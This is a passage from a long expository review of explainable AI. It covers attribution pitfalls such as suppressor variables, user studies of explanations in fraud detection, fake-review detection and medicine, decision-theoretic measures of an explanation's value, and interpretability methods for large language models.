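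Whether the model "uses" age also depends on the kind of change considered. If an auditor edits patient B's age in the database and leaves blood pressure unchanged, the prediction switches from ill to healthy. If patient B actually gets older, blood pressure rises too, and the prediction stays the same.

Knowledge of causes can resolve this. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient who eats breakfast before a blood-sugar test. In the paper's formula, blood sugar is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. After 30 grams, a reading of 130 suggests diabetes, because the expected reading is 97 without it and 137 with it. After 110 grams, the same reading suggests no diabetes, because the expected reading without it is 129. Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates counting against diabetes, and a careless reader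 could conclude that a big breakfast protects against the disease.

Martin and Haufe change the calculation so that it treats the other features as if someone had set them rather than just observed them. If someone sets the blood sugar, breakfast is no longer informative about diabetes, and the value for breakfast drops to zero. This calculation requires a diagram of what causes what, which neither the model nor the data can generally supply. Comparing each feature with the target separately would also avoid suppressors, but it would miss features that matter only in combination.

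### Defining the question first

Haufe and colleagues blame these misreadings on the way researchers develop methods. The paper that introduced LIME, for example, doesn't define which features would be the correct ones to highlight. The algorithm itself becomes the definition of importance, so nobody can show that it is wrong. They want researchers to work in a different order:

1. Find out what people need to know in a particular use.
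2. Turn that need into a formal problem with stated requirements.
3. Design a method to solve the problem.
4. Analyse mathematically whether the method meets the requirements.
5. Test it on data for which the right explanation is known.
6. Improve it in other respects, such as robustness.

One requirement they propose is the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically related to the target on their own. SHAP violates this requirement in the blood-pressure example.

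The process starts with people's needs, so it is as problem-centric as the ICML checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues, but it requires a mathematical definition before anyone builds a method.

In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) agree that every method needs a purpose but reject the claim that the methods are wrong. An explanation has to be simpler than the model, so it must leave things out. In their view, methods such as SHAP "do nothing wrong; they describe the formal aspects they describe".

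The weight of −1 correctly describes the model. A hospital whose age records had become unreliable would need to know that the model's predictions depend on them, and a method that gave age a score of zero would hide this. Haufe and colleagues consider the statistical association property necessary for diagnosing models as well as for scientific discovery. That requirement seems right for the biomarker search but too strong for the hospital.

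An earlier paper by Haufe and other co-authors, *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, comes closer to this position. It contrasts a surgeon deciding where to remove brain tissue with a computer interface that lets paralysed patients communicate. An electrode that records only noise could improve the interface by letting the model subtract that noise. But the surgeon needs to know where a brain function originates, and a large weight on that electrode would point to the wrong place.

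Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need explanations when they can't fully specify their goals, so it may not be possible to formally define everything people want. But a bank can still define what an attribution measures, even if it can't define fairness.

### What shoppers preferred

A study of fake-review detection shows that people can strongly prefer an explanation written for them. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. The interviewees tended to trust short, plain reviews that mentioned good and bad points, and to distrust long, promotional or contradictory ones. The researchers put these cues into a prompt telling ChatGPT to classify a review and give reasons in the same terms. They then used a second prompt to have it turn the answer into a "convincing,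 trustworthy explanation" for a shopper.

For comparison, they highlighted words in the review using layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers to score each word. An online panel of 166 people compared the two explanations for six reviews on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

Participants preferred the written explanations to the highlighting on all six qualities measured. The averages included 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for requiring less mental effort. Participants often found the highlighting confusing or arbitrary, though a few liked how quick it was and some wanted a combination. Satisfaction and understandability had a correlation of 0.99, so people were probably expressing a general preference rather than judging each quality separately.

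The two explanations came from different classifiers, so the study is a poor test of whether people prefer an unfaithful explanation to a faithful one. Naveed and colleagues also didn't measure faithfulness. They designed the written explanations to follow shoppers' reasoning rather than the classifier's, and they prompted ChatGPT to give its verdict before its reasons, so the reasons may not have produced the verdict. Because ChatGPT classified all six reviews correctly, no participant saw a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer.

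The study also did not measure whether people made better decisions. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews in which explanations, including heat maps, improved decisions, so people may find highlighting useful even if they dislike it.

Preferences can also reflect what people already expect. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of how a network recognised animals in photographs. Some of their choices correlated strongly with the features they had expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. If the network had recognised elephants by the grass around them, few people would probably have chosen a faithful explanation. In the fake-review interviews, one person had believed that fake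 reviews were long and polished, then found that they weren't always. An explanation written to fit that belief would have reinforced the mistake.

### Leaving things out and making things up

A simplified explanation can be true, but whether its omissions matter depends on its purpose. Freiesleben and König point out that a counterfactual meant to help someone get a different result should leave out age, because nobody can become younger. A counterfactual meant to help someone contest a decision may need to include age, since leaving it out could hide evidence from, for example, a loan applicant who suspects discrimination.

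An approximation can be acceptable too, if the user knows roughly how large the error is and it is too small to affect what they do.

Relaxing faithfulness becomes deception when someone presents good reasons for a decision as the actual reasons. Freiesleben and König call the good reasons a justification and reserve "explanation" for the actual ones. One written explanation in the fake-review study was that the reviewer had bought the same toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday. Shoppers can check this against the review, and can disagree that it is suspicious, since people do buy two of the same toy. It is relevant evidence however the classifier works. But the heading, "Why we marked this review as Fake", made a claim about the classifier that nobody had tested. "Signs that this review may be fake" would have kept the evidence without making that claim.

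Naveed and colleagues recognise that explanations can be persuasive but misleading. They propose judging an explanation by its "model-fit" (whether people can understand and check how the system decided) and its "world-fit" (whether it connects the decision to evidence people can assess). A shopper might reasonably care more about world-fit, but a lender in the United States cannot put it first, because the reasons on a refusal notice must be the ones the lender actually used.

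### Locating the failure

*Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes failures of the system from failures that arise when people interpret a technically sound explanation. The table applies the paper's categories to cases already described.

| Failure | Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | System | The prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful | A written explanation gives reasons the classifier didn't use |
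| Competing | System | Parts of one explanation seem to conflict | Blood pressure counts for the disease and age against it, though the two rise together |
| Unstable | System | Similar cases get different explanations | Two similar applicants get opposite advice |
| Incompatible | System | Different methods disagree | For the refused loan, SHAP emphasises income and the gradient emphasises debt |
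| Mismatch | User | The explanation has the wrong form or goal | Shoppers who want reasons get highlighted words |
| Counterintuitive | User | The content contradicts what an expert knows | A doctor sees a large weight on a feature unrelated to the disease |
| Biased inference | User | The reader draws an unsupported conclusion | A patient concludes that a big breakfast prevents diabetes |

An unstable or counterintuitive explanation is not always faulty. An unstable one may accurately reflect a model whose output changes abruptly, and a counterintuitive one may reveal an error in the model.

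The suppressor's weight is faithful, so it isn't misleading in this sense. The biomarker search is best called a mismatch, because the researcher wants to learn about the disease but gets a description of the model. Bove and colleagues class mismatches as user-specific, although they trace them to designers who didn't consider users' needs. Haufe and colleagues put more of the blame on the method, because its developers never stated what conclusions its scores support.

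Bove and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness first, partly because developers can do this without users. If developers don't check it first, correcting one failure can cause another. For example, replacing highlighted words with a written explanation may correct a mismatch but mislead people about the classifier. Bove and colleagues also list building experts' knowledge into an explanation as a remedy for counterintuitive results, but this carries a similar risk. Doctors expect a chest X-ray model to rely on the lungs, and an explanation adjusted to that expectation could have hidden the network's reliance on the word "portable".

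## Whether fitting the explanation to the task improves decisions

Supporters of problem-centric explainability expect people to make better decisions when an explanation suits their task. To test this, researchers have to define what makes one decision better than another and calculate the most an explanation could help. Guo, Ustun and Hullman do both in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty.

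### Three values of an explanation

Their framework describes a task in four parts. In their main example, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy.

- The actions are the available options: a biopsy or no biopsy.
- The states are the possible facts: the patient has the disease or doesn't. The doctor doesn't know which is true.
- The utility function scores each action in each state. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. No biopsy scores a fixed amount, here 0.5.
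- The prior is the probability of each state before the doctor knows anything about the patient.

Suppose half of the patients have a risk of 0.6 and the other half have no risk, so the prior probability of disease is 0.3. A doctor who knows only this prior would score 0.3 on average by doing a biopsy on everyone and 0.5 by doing no biopsies, so doing none is better. If the doctor can tell the two groups apart from their features, such as a radiograph, they can score 0.6 on average by doing biopsies on the first group and 0.5 by doing none on the second, which raises the overall average from 0.50 to 0.55.

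If the first group's risk were 0.4 instead of 0.6, the features would not help with this decision. The doctor could still tell the groups apart, but a biopsy would never beat 0.5. An explanation could then give the doctor a perfect understanding of the risk without improving any decisions.

Guo and colleagues define three values. The theoretic value is how much a perfectly rational person gains from knowing the features rather than only the prior. The human-complementary value is the part of the possible gain that people's own decisions don't already capture. The behavioural value is how much people's average score changes when they receive the explanation, which only an experiment can measure.

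Suppose real doctors who see the radiograph and the model's prediction do a biopsy on everyone in the first group and, by mistake, on one in ten in the second. They score 0.525. An explanation then helps them avoid half of the unnecessary biopsies, and their score rises to 0.5375.

| Value | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic | 0.55 − 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Human-complementary | 0.55 − 0.525 | 0.025 |
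| Behavioural | 0.5375 − 0.525 | 0.0125 |

An improvement of 0.0125 looks negligible by itself, but it is half of what any explanation could have added for these doctors.

The theoretic value doesn't depend on which explanation the doctor gets. A perfectly rational person who already sees the features and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them:

*R*(features, prediction, explanation) = *R*(features, prediction),

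where *R* is the best expected score that someone with this information can achieve. Such a person knows how every combination of features and prediction relates to the disease. A heat map or a set of SHAP values is the result of a calculation on the same information, and a calculation can lose information about the patient but can't add any. The prediction itself is redundant for the same reason if the person sees everything the model sees.

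Real doctors can overlook a shadow on a radiograph, and a heat map may draw their attention to it. Such an explanation therefore helps only to the extent that people fall short of the ideal. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post about the work, Jessica Hullman distinguishes this indirect help from direct information about the state, such as the probability that a prediction is correct. She finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such probabilities as explainable AI.

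Hullman recommends checking the theoretic value first, then the human-complementary value, and running an experiment only if both are high. This order is problem-centric because the first check can show that a task is unsuitable for testing any explanation method. The checks require an agreed way to score decisions and a true answer. An applicant who thinks a bank's rule is unfair may have neither, and Hullman accepts that a fuller account should cover such cases. A bank's legal duty to explain a refusal doesn't depend on whether the explanation improves anyone's decisions.

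### Estimates from radiographs and reviews

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the biopsy decision using two hospital datasets, MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR, again scoring no biopsy at 0.5. The theoretic value was about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline score. Because no two radiographs are identical, each one would appear to predict the patient's condition perfectly in a naive calculation. They avoided this by grouping similar cases and testing the groups on new data.

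They then calculated how much a rational person could learn, without seeing the radiograph, from each of four explanations: LIME, SHAP, a similar case with the same predicted label, and a similar case with a different predicted label. Both kinds of similar case were worth more than LIME or SHAP, but all four were worth much less than 0.12. A doctor would still need the radiograph for most of the useful information.

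The researchers acknowledge that this comparison can't show which explanation would help doctors most, because an explanation with little information of its own might still direct a doctor's attention to the right place. No doctors took part, and the "human" decisions came from rules applied to radiologists' reports.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments with people. In the first, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Heat maps from LIME raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points, and similar examples raised it by 8. Heat maps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, which suggests that much of the benefit may not have come from information about the model. People judged deception poorly without help, which left plenty of room for improvement.

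In the second experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. They included explanations written by experts and an adaptive version that switched between explaining one possible answer and explaining both. Neither clearly outperformed the fixed versions. This compares an adapted explanation with a generic one, but the adapted version had little chance of doing better on this task because the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own decisions lacked. Guo and colleagues say their framework would have predicted the result, although they already knew it when they did the analysis.

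### The first fraud experiment

Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, tested explanations on professionals doing their usual work. An online retailer used a random forest to score each payment's risk of fraud. The system automatically approved payments with low scores and declined those with high scores, and analysts reviewed the uncertain ones in between.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) asked three of these analysts to approve or decline 1,300 past payments from the uncertain range, selected so that half were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the data about each payment, then the data and the model's score, and finally an explanation as well.

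The explanations came from LIME, Tree SHAP and TreeInterpreter, Ando Saabas's older method for tree models. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they pointed towards fraud and green if they pointed away from it.

| Information shown | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
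| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With Tree SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

The score made analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to about chance. Accuracy was higher with each kind of explanation than with the score alone, but lower than with only the data. The differences between the explanations and the score alone were not significant, even at the lenient 10% significance level.

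Analysts decided fastest with TreeInterpreter's explanations. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in almost 90% of them. Jesus and colleagues suspect that this repetition is why the analysts liked LIME least.

### The second fraud experiment

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) argued that the first experiment differed too much from the analysts' real job. They recruited the same analysts and tested the same three methods, but used the actual fraud rate among reviewed payments, 15%. Analysts could also escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they normally can.

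The researchers added two placebo explanations, one listing randomly chosen features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp. If a placebo worked as well as SHAP, any benefit from SHAP would probably come from seeing an explanation at all rather than from its content. Each of the seven conditions had 500 payments.

They also replaced accuracy with a measure of money, percent dollar regret (PDR):

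PDR = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions.

With the chosen weights, approving a legitimate $100 payment is worth $400, because the customer is likely to return. Declining it loses only $80, because the customer may pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300, partly because it may attract more fraud.

Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100, of which three are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would bring in 17 × $400 = $6,800. An analyst who declines two legitimate payments and approves one fraudulent one is 85% accurate and loses $160 + $300 = $460, for a PDR of 6.8%. An analyst who approves everything is also 85% accurate but loses $900, for a PDR of 13.2%.

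| Information shown | PDR (lower is better) | Accuracy | Average time | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 s | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 s | 2.2% |
| With Tree SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 s | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 s | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 s | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 s | 1.2% |
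| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 s | 1.6% |

The score saved analysts almost 30 seconds per payment and made them more accurate, though it didn't significantly reduce PDR. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve PDR or accuracy over the score alone, and it slowed the analysts down. The placebos did about as well as the real methods.

The analysts still felt that the real explanations helped. They said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone and 36% of the time with LIME, although LIME had the worst PDR. They rated the placebos much lower, so they could tell good explanations from bad ones, but this didn't lead to better decisions.

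### Why the second design found no benefit

In the first experiment, the score had apparently lowered the analysts' accuracy, and explanations seemed to recover some of the loss. In the second, the analysts did well with the score alone, so there was no such loss to recover. The artificial fraud rate may explain part of the difference, because analysts used to seeing little fraud are likely to approve too many payments when half of them are fraudulent.

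Improvements also looked smaller under the new measure. The score raised accuracy by 5.6 percentage points but lowered PDR by only 0.6, because it mainly helped analysts avoid declining legitimate payments, which is the cheaper mistake. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model and the analysts detected the same signs of fraud. If so, the explanations gave the analysts more to read but little new information.

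The two results conflict less than the second paper implies. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that explanations produced a statistically significant increase in accuracy in the first experiment, but Jesus and colleagues reported that the increase over the score alone was not significant. Neither experiment firmly established a benefit. The second experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most.

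The second experiment had three analysts and only about 75 fraudulent payments per condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, with Tree SHAP first among the explanations and the random features near the end. Tree SHAP slowed the analysts more than the random features did, perhaps because they had learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the random features.

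Both experiments evaluated explanations at the most demanding of Doshi-Velez and Kim's three levels, with real users doing the real task. But they tested general-purpose methods. In interviews afterwards, the analysts instead wanted to know how the highlighted features related to past decisions, and they suggested rearranging the screen so that the relevant data came first. Amarasinghe and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop methods for specific uses. Their results are a good reason to try this but don't show that it would work.

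### Simulated users

Experiments like these are expensive, so researchers usually test only a few methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* proposes screening methods first with simulated users, called SimEvals. A SimEval is a machine-learning model that receives the same information as a person in the experiment:

1. The researchers define a question with a known answer, such as "Would the output rise if this feature increased?"
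2. They collect many cases, each with its explanation and the right answer.
3. They train one simulated user for each explanation method and measure its accuracy on new cases.

If a simulated user does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little usable information about the answer. If the simulated user does much better, the information is there, though a person might not find it.

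The researchers compared simulated users with people on three tasks. In forward simulation, the user predicts the model's output. In counterfactual reasoning, the user says whether raising a feature would raise the output. In the third task, the user says whether the model's training data listed the average age instead of the true age for some high earners. The human data came from an earlier study for the first task and from online workers for the other two.

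| Question | Explanation | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the model predict? | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors (rules) | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Would the output rise? | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| | Additive model's curves | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% |
| Were the data faulty? | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | Additive model's curves | 100% | 64.4% |
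| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | Prediction only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

These results support the problem-centric claim more directly than the fraud experiments, because the best method changes with the question. LIME helped people judge the effect of raising a feature, and SHAP didn't, as the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues would suggest. The result was reversed when people had to find the fault in the data.

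The evidence is limited because the two new studies tested each explanation with only 20 participants, and the average for LIME on the second question has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The participants were online workers answering artificial questions, and they practised on 15 cases before the test. People also did much worse than the simulated users, so researchers can use a SimEval to choose which method to try, but not to predict how much it will help.

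In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied SimEvals to the payments from the second fraud experiment. Each simulated analyst trained on 1,000 payments and then judged 500. PDR was 9.7% with the score alone, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with Tree SHAP and 10.3% with LIME. The margins of error overlapped, so, as in the experiment, no method clearly helped.

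A perfectly rational analyst couldn't have gained from these explanations. A simulated analyst that had learned from only 1,000 payments might have, because the explanations could have conveyed some of what the fraud model had learned from far more data. If they did, the effect was too small to detect in this sample.

LIME may have done poorly with the real analysts because its cases were harder. Each method in the study had its own set of payments, and the fraud model's own PDR was 16.4% on LIME's set but 10.2% on TreeInterpreter's.

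The simulated analysts matched real ones on average, but they were no better than the fraud model's score at predicting an analyst's decision on a particular payment. Martin and colleagues therefore see SimEvals as a way to choose what to test on people. They used SimEvals to suggest a new design that shows analysts only the score and the six features in an explanation, instead of all 112 features. Removing the other features made almost no difference to the simulated analyst's performance with TreeInterpreter but significantly reduced it with LIME. The study did not show that real analysts would work faster or as well with so little information.

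Guo and colleagues used a more humanlike stand-in for people, the language model Qwen3-14B, to judge whether another model had learned from toxic comments. The explanations listed internal features of the other model. Three features contained almost all the information a rational judge could use, but Qwen3-14B failed to use much of it. Its accuracy rose by only 2 percentage points with three features and by 4 with five.

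In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to model such failures. They asked people how they reasoned with different explanations, wrote programs that followed the same strategies, and compared the programs' decisions with people's. This kind of model can help explain why people miss a usable pattern, unlike a SimEval, which looks for any such pattern.

### What the averages hide

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. *Explanations are a Means to an End* describes it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, but 370 is the number of effect sizes, or measured comparisons. An experiment with several conditions can supply many of these.

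The effect sizes are in Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23), but better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). The second comparison matters more when law or safety requires a person to make the final decision.

Whether people received explanations made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to the task and to whether people or the AI are better at it. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment, people were 81% accurate at classifying birds, the AI was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. At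 detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

The meta-analysis's finding about explanations is weaker than it sounds, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared conditions with explanations against other conditions that often involved different tasks and people. To be included, an experiment had to measure people alone, AI alone and the two together, but it didn't have to compare the same AI with and without an explanation.

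The average effect could also be near zero because explanations help with some tasks and do harm with others. Vaccaro and colleagues expected such interactions, for example between explanations and the type of AI, but had too few studies to detect them.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, found signs of an interaction between explanations and feedback in the same 370 effect sizes. Feedback here means telling participants the right answer after each case. When participants got explanations without feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but its margin of error included zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

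People may need feedback to learn when an explanation signals a mistake. But only 24 effect sizes in the collection involved both explanations and feedback, and no experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. If people do need feedback, a problem-centric designer should ask how soon users find out whether their decisions were right, as well as what they want to know.

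*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives another reason why most explanations disappoint. It argues that an explanation helps only if it lets people check the AI's advice. It reports that, in most papers, explanations were no better than simpler information, such as the AI's accuracy or confidence, at helping people and AI together outperform either alone. Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without proving an answer right, by prompting people to use knowledge the model lacks. For example, a doctor who sees that a model didn't take a patient's recent operation into account can't verify the diagnosis from that, but has good reason to reconsider it.

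### Trials in medicine

Medical studies show that the form of an explanation can change its effect. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with AI advice. The advice came with a heat map, a written explanation, both or neither. Written explanations led people to rely on the AI too much, but combining them with heat maps was most useful. The results also depended on whether the explanation was correct, and on whether it and the advice were both right or both wrong.

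A larger study of skin disease, published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, compared different users. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, almost 800 people took part, from members of the public to primary care physicians. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that some saw only a prediction and the model's confidence, while others also saw similar images or other explanations.

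Persuasive explanations written by a language model made members of the public more likely to trust the AI whether it was right or wrong. The effect was much weaker among people with clinical training. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, and that people often found vague explanations more convincing. People also relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion.

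The study supports one part of the problem-centric view, because the same explanation affected people differently depending on their expertise. It also suggests that for some users, no explanation is best. A procedure that matches each of the users' questions to an explanation method could easily overlook that option.

Medical students may be especially vulnerable to misleading explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 of them. Misleading explanations significantly reduced their diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones brought no significant improvement over no explanation. The students' confidence did not indicate whether a misleading explanation had caused an error. A hospital that plans to give trainees explanations therefore needs to know how often those explanations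 will be wrong, even if they suit the trainees' questions well.

Outside medicine, *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (2025) compared styles of explanation in process monitoring, where a model predicts the outcome of a business process that is still running. Counterfactuals significantly improved people's performance, mainly when the researchers had labelled the AI as inaccurate. People who believed it was accurate did worse with the same explanations, perhaps because they accepted the predictions without studying the reasons. The benefit of a well-chosen style can therefore depend on what people are told about the AI's accuracy.

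### Testing the fit itself

Many of these studies used a realistic task, but that alone doesn't test whether an explanation designed for the task works better than a generic one.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What it can show about fit |
|---|---|---|
| Jesus and colleagues; Amarasinghe and colleagues | Generic attributions, a score and raw data on one real task | Whether generic methods help |
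| Vaccaro and colleagues | Results with and without explanations across many tasks | Whether explanations help on average |
| *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* | Existing methods on three questions | Whether the best method depends on the question |
| *Fool Me Once?* | Formats on one medical task | Which format suits that task |
| Skin-disease study | Several explanations for people with different expertise | Whether the effect depends on the user |

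Some explicitly human-centred tools have had less demanding evaluations. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues asked three specialists for their opinions of XALIGN, which displays rules and several kinds of attribution side by side, but didn't measure whether it improved their decisions. The specialists found it useful for identifying influential features and avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in explainable AI struggled to connect the rules to the attributions.

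Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with user studies and listed only about 20 that measured how well people and AI performed together. They found that explanations generally made people feel they understood a model better, but had mixed effects on tests of their understanding.

A bank could test whether explanations should fit the task by trying two types, counterfactuals and attributions, with both refused applicants and loan officers. It would randomly assign each applicant one type, then count how many in each group later qualified for a loan. It would do the same with loan officers and count how many errors they found in applications. If the problem-centric claim is right, counterfactuals would work better for applicants and attributions for officers. If one type worked better for both, the bank could use it for everyone.

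The bank would also need comparison groups that received neither explanation, because both might be useless. Officers in the comparison group could see only the score. A US lender must tell applicants why it refused them, so applicants in its comparison group would get the ordinary legal notice.

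## How to choose when a model has no single use

A bank knows who will read an explanation of its credit model and roughly what they will do with it. A large language model, such as the one behind a chatbot, may draft a letter, check a contract and discuss a rash within the same hour, for people with little in common. Its developer can't interview them all and doesn't know most of its uses. Rudin's advice to use a readable model is also hard to follow here. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports some progress on readable networks but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable models.

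### What the methods need

People who can only send a model text and read its replies have two options. They can delete part of the prompt, run the model again and see how the answer changes, which is a simple form of attribution. They can also read the model's written reasoning, if the vendor shows it. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026), from the University of Oxford, gives the example of a family doctor who uses AI to help with a diagnosis, and warns that written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what happens inside a model. The doctor could follow every step and still not know whether those steps led to the diagnosis.

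Other methods use activations, the numbers a network computes between receiving text and producing a reply. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property of the text from the activations, such as whether a passage is about baseball. It needs labelled examples, so somebody has to decide beforehand what to look for. It also finds only a correlation, because activations can contain information that has no effect on the network's answer.

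A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations in a form that people may find easier to read. It turns an activation *x* into a long list of numbers, one for each of perhaps 131,000 "features", and then rebuilds *x* from the list. In this research, a feature is a pattern inside the network rather than an input such as income. Training minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of active features),

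where *x̂* is the rebuilt activation and λ is the penalty for each feature used. With a high penalty, only about ten features may be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will match one concept, whereas a single neuron often responds to several. The SAE learns without labelled examples, so a person or a language model has to name the features afterwards.

Circuit analysis traces how some features activate others, layer by layer, until the network produces a word. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that understanding the circuits for one prompt took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

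| Method | Access needed | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting parts of the prompt | Inputs and outputs | Regulators, and companies that rent the model |
| Written reasoning | Outputs, if the vendor shows the reasoning | Users, operators and outside auditors |
| Gradient attribution | The network's weights | Developers, and auditors with deep access |
| Probe | Activations and labelled examples | Developers who monitor for a known problem |
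| SAE | Activations, in very large numbers for training | Researchers and auditors who don't know what to look for |
| Circuit analysis | Weights, activations and expert time | Researchers |

People affected by a decision get the least from these methods. If a bank used a language model to assess loan files, a rejected applicant might get to read the model's reasoning, but only the bank could check that reasoning by changing the file and running the model again.

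### General understanding or tested tools

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) describes a debate between "ambitious" interpretability, the attempt to understand neural networks fully from the bottom up, and "pragmatic" interpretability, which is work on safety problems where researchers can measure success. The pragmatic side is problem-centric. The ambitious side puts knowledge of the model before any particular use, though it isn't quite model-centric in the sense of picking a method by model type.

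General understanding is attractive because nobody can list in advance all the ways a model might fail. A lie detector, for example, won't reveal that the model also writes insecure code. Gao (2025) argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that understanding a network's mechanisms can make it much easier to find out what is going wrong. The paper also reports progress towards circuits that are simpler and rigorously faithful.

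Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects wide benefits from looking inside models. Developers might be able to block all jailbreaks, the prompts that get a model to break its rules, and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. He also says that opacity is a legal obstacle in areas such as mortgage assessment, where lenders have to explain their decisions. But the mortgage example supports the narrower aim of explaining individual decisions, because a lender could give the reasons for a refusal without understanding the rest of the network.

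A reader commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objects that full understanding is impossible, because AI systems inherit much of the world's detail and no person can hold all of it in their head. Researchers could aim instead to be able to answer any particular question about a model, given enough time, but they would need a way to decide which questions to answer first.

General understanding may be more achievable than it seemed a few years ago. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can understand most neurons directly, even in models with trillions of parameters. In the last layer of one well-known image network, the share of neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100% after ordinary improvements to the network's design. If the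 hypothesis is right, researchers may not need SAEs to untangle a network before studying it, but they would still have to work out what millions of readable neurons do together.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

SAEs were the ambitious side's most popular general tool. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared them with simpler methods on two tasks, using two small open models from Google, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each layer tested, it used 500 concepts taken from the labels of existing SAE features. In the detection task, a method had to recognise whether a passage contained a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the steering task, the method had to make the model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions.

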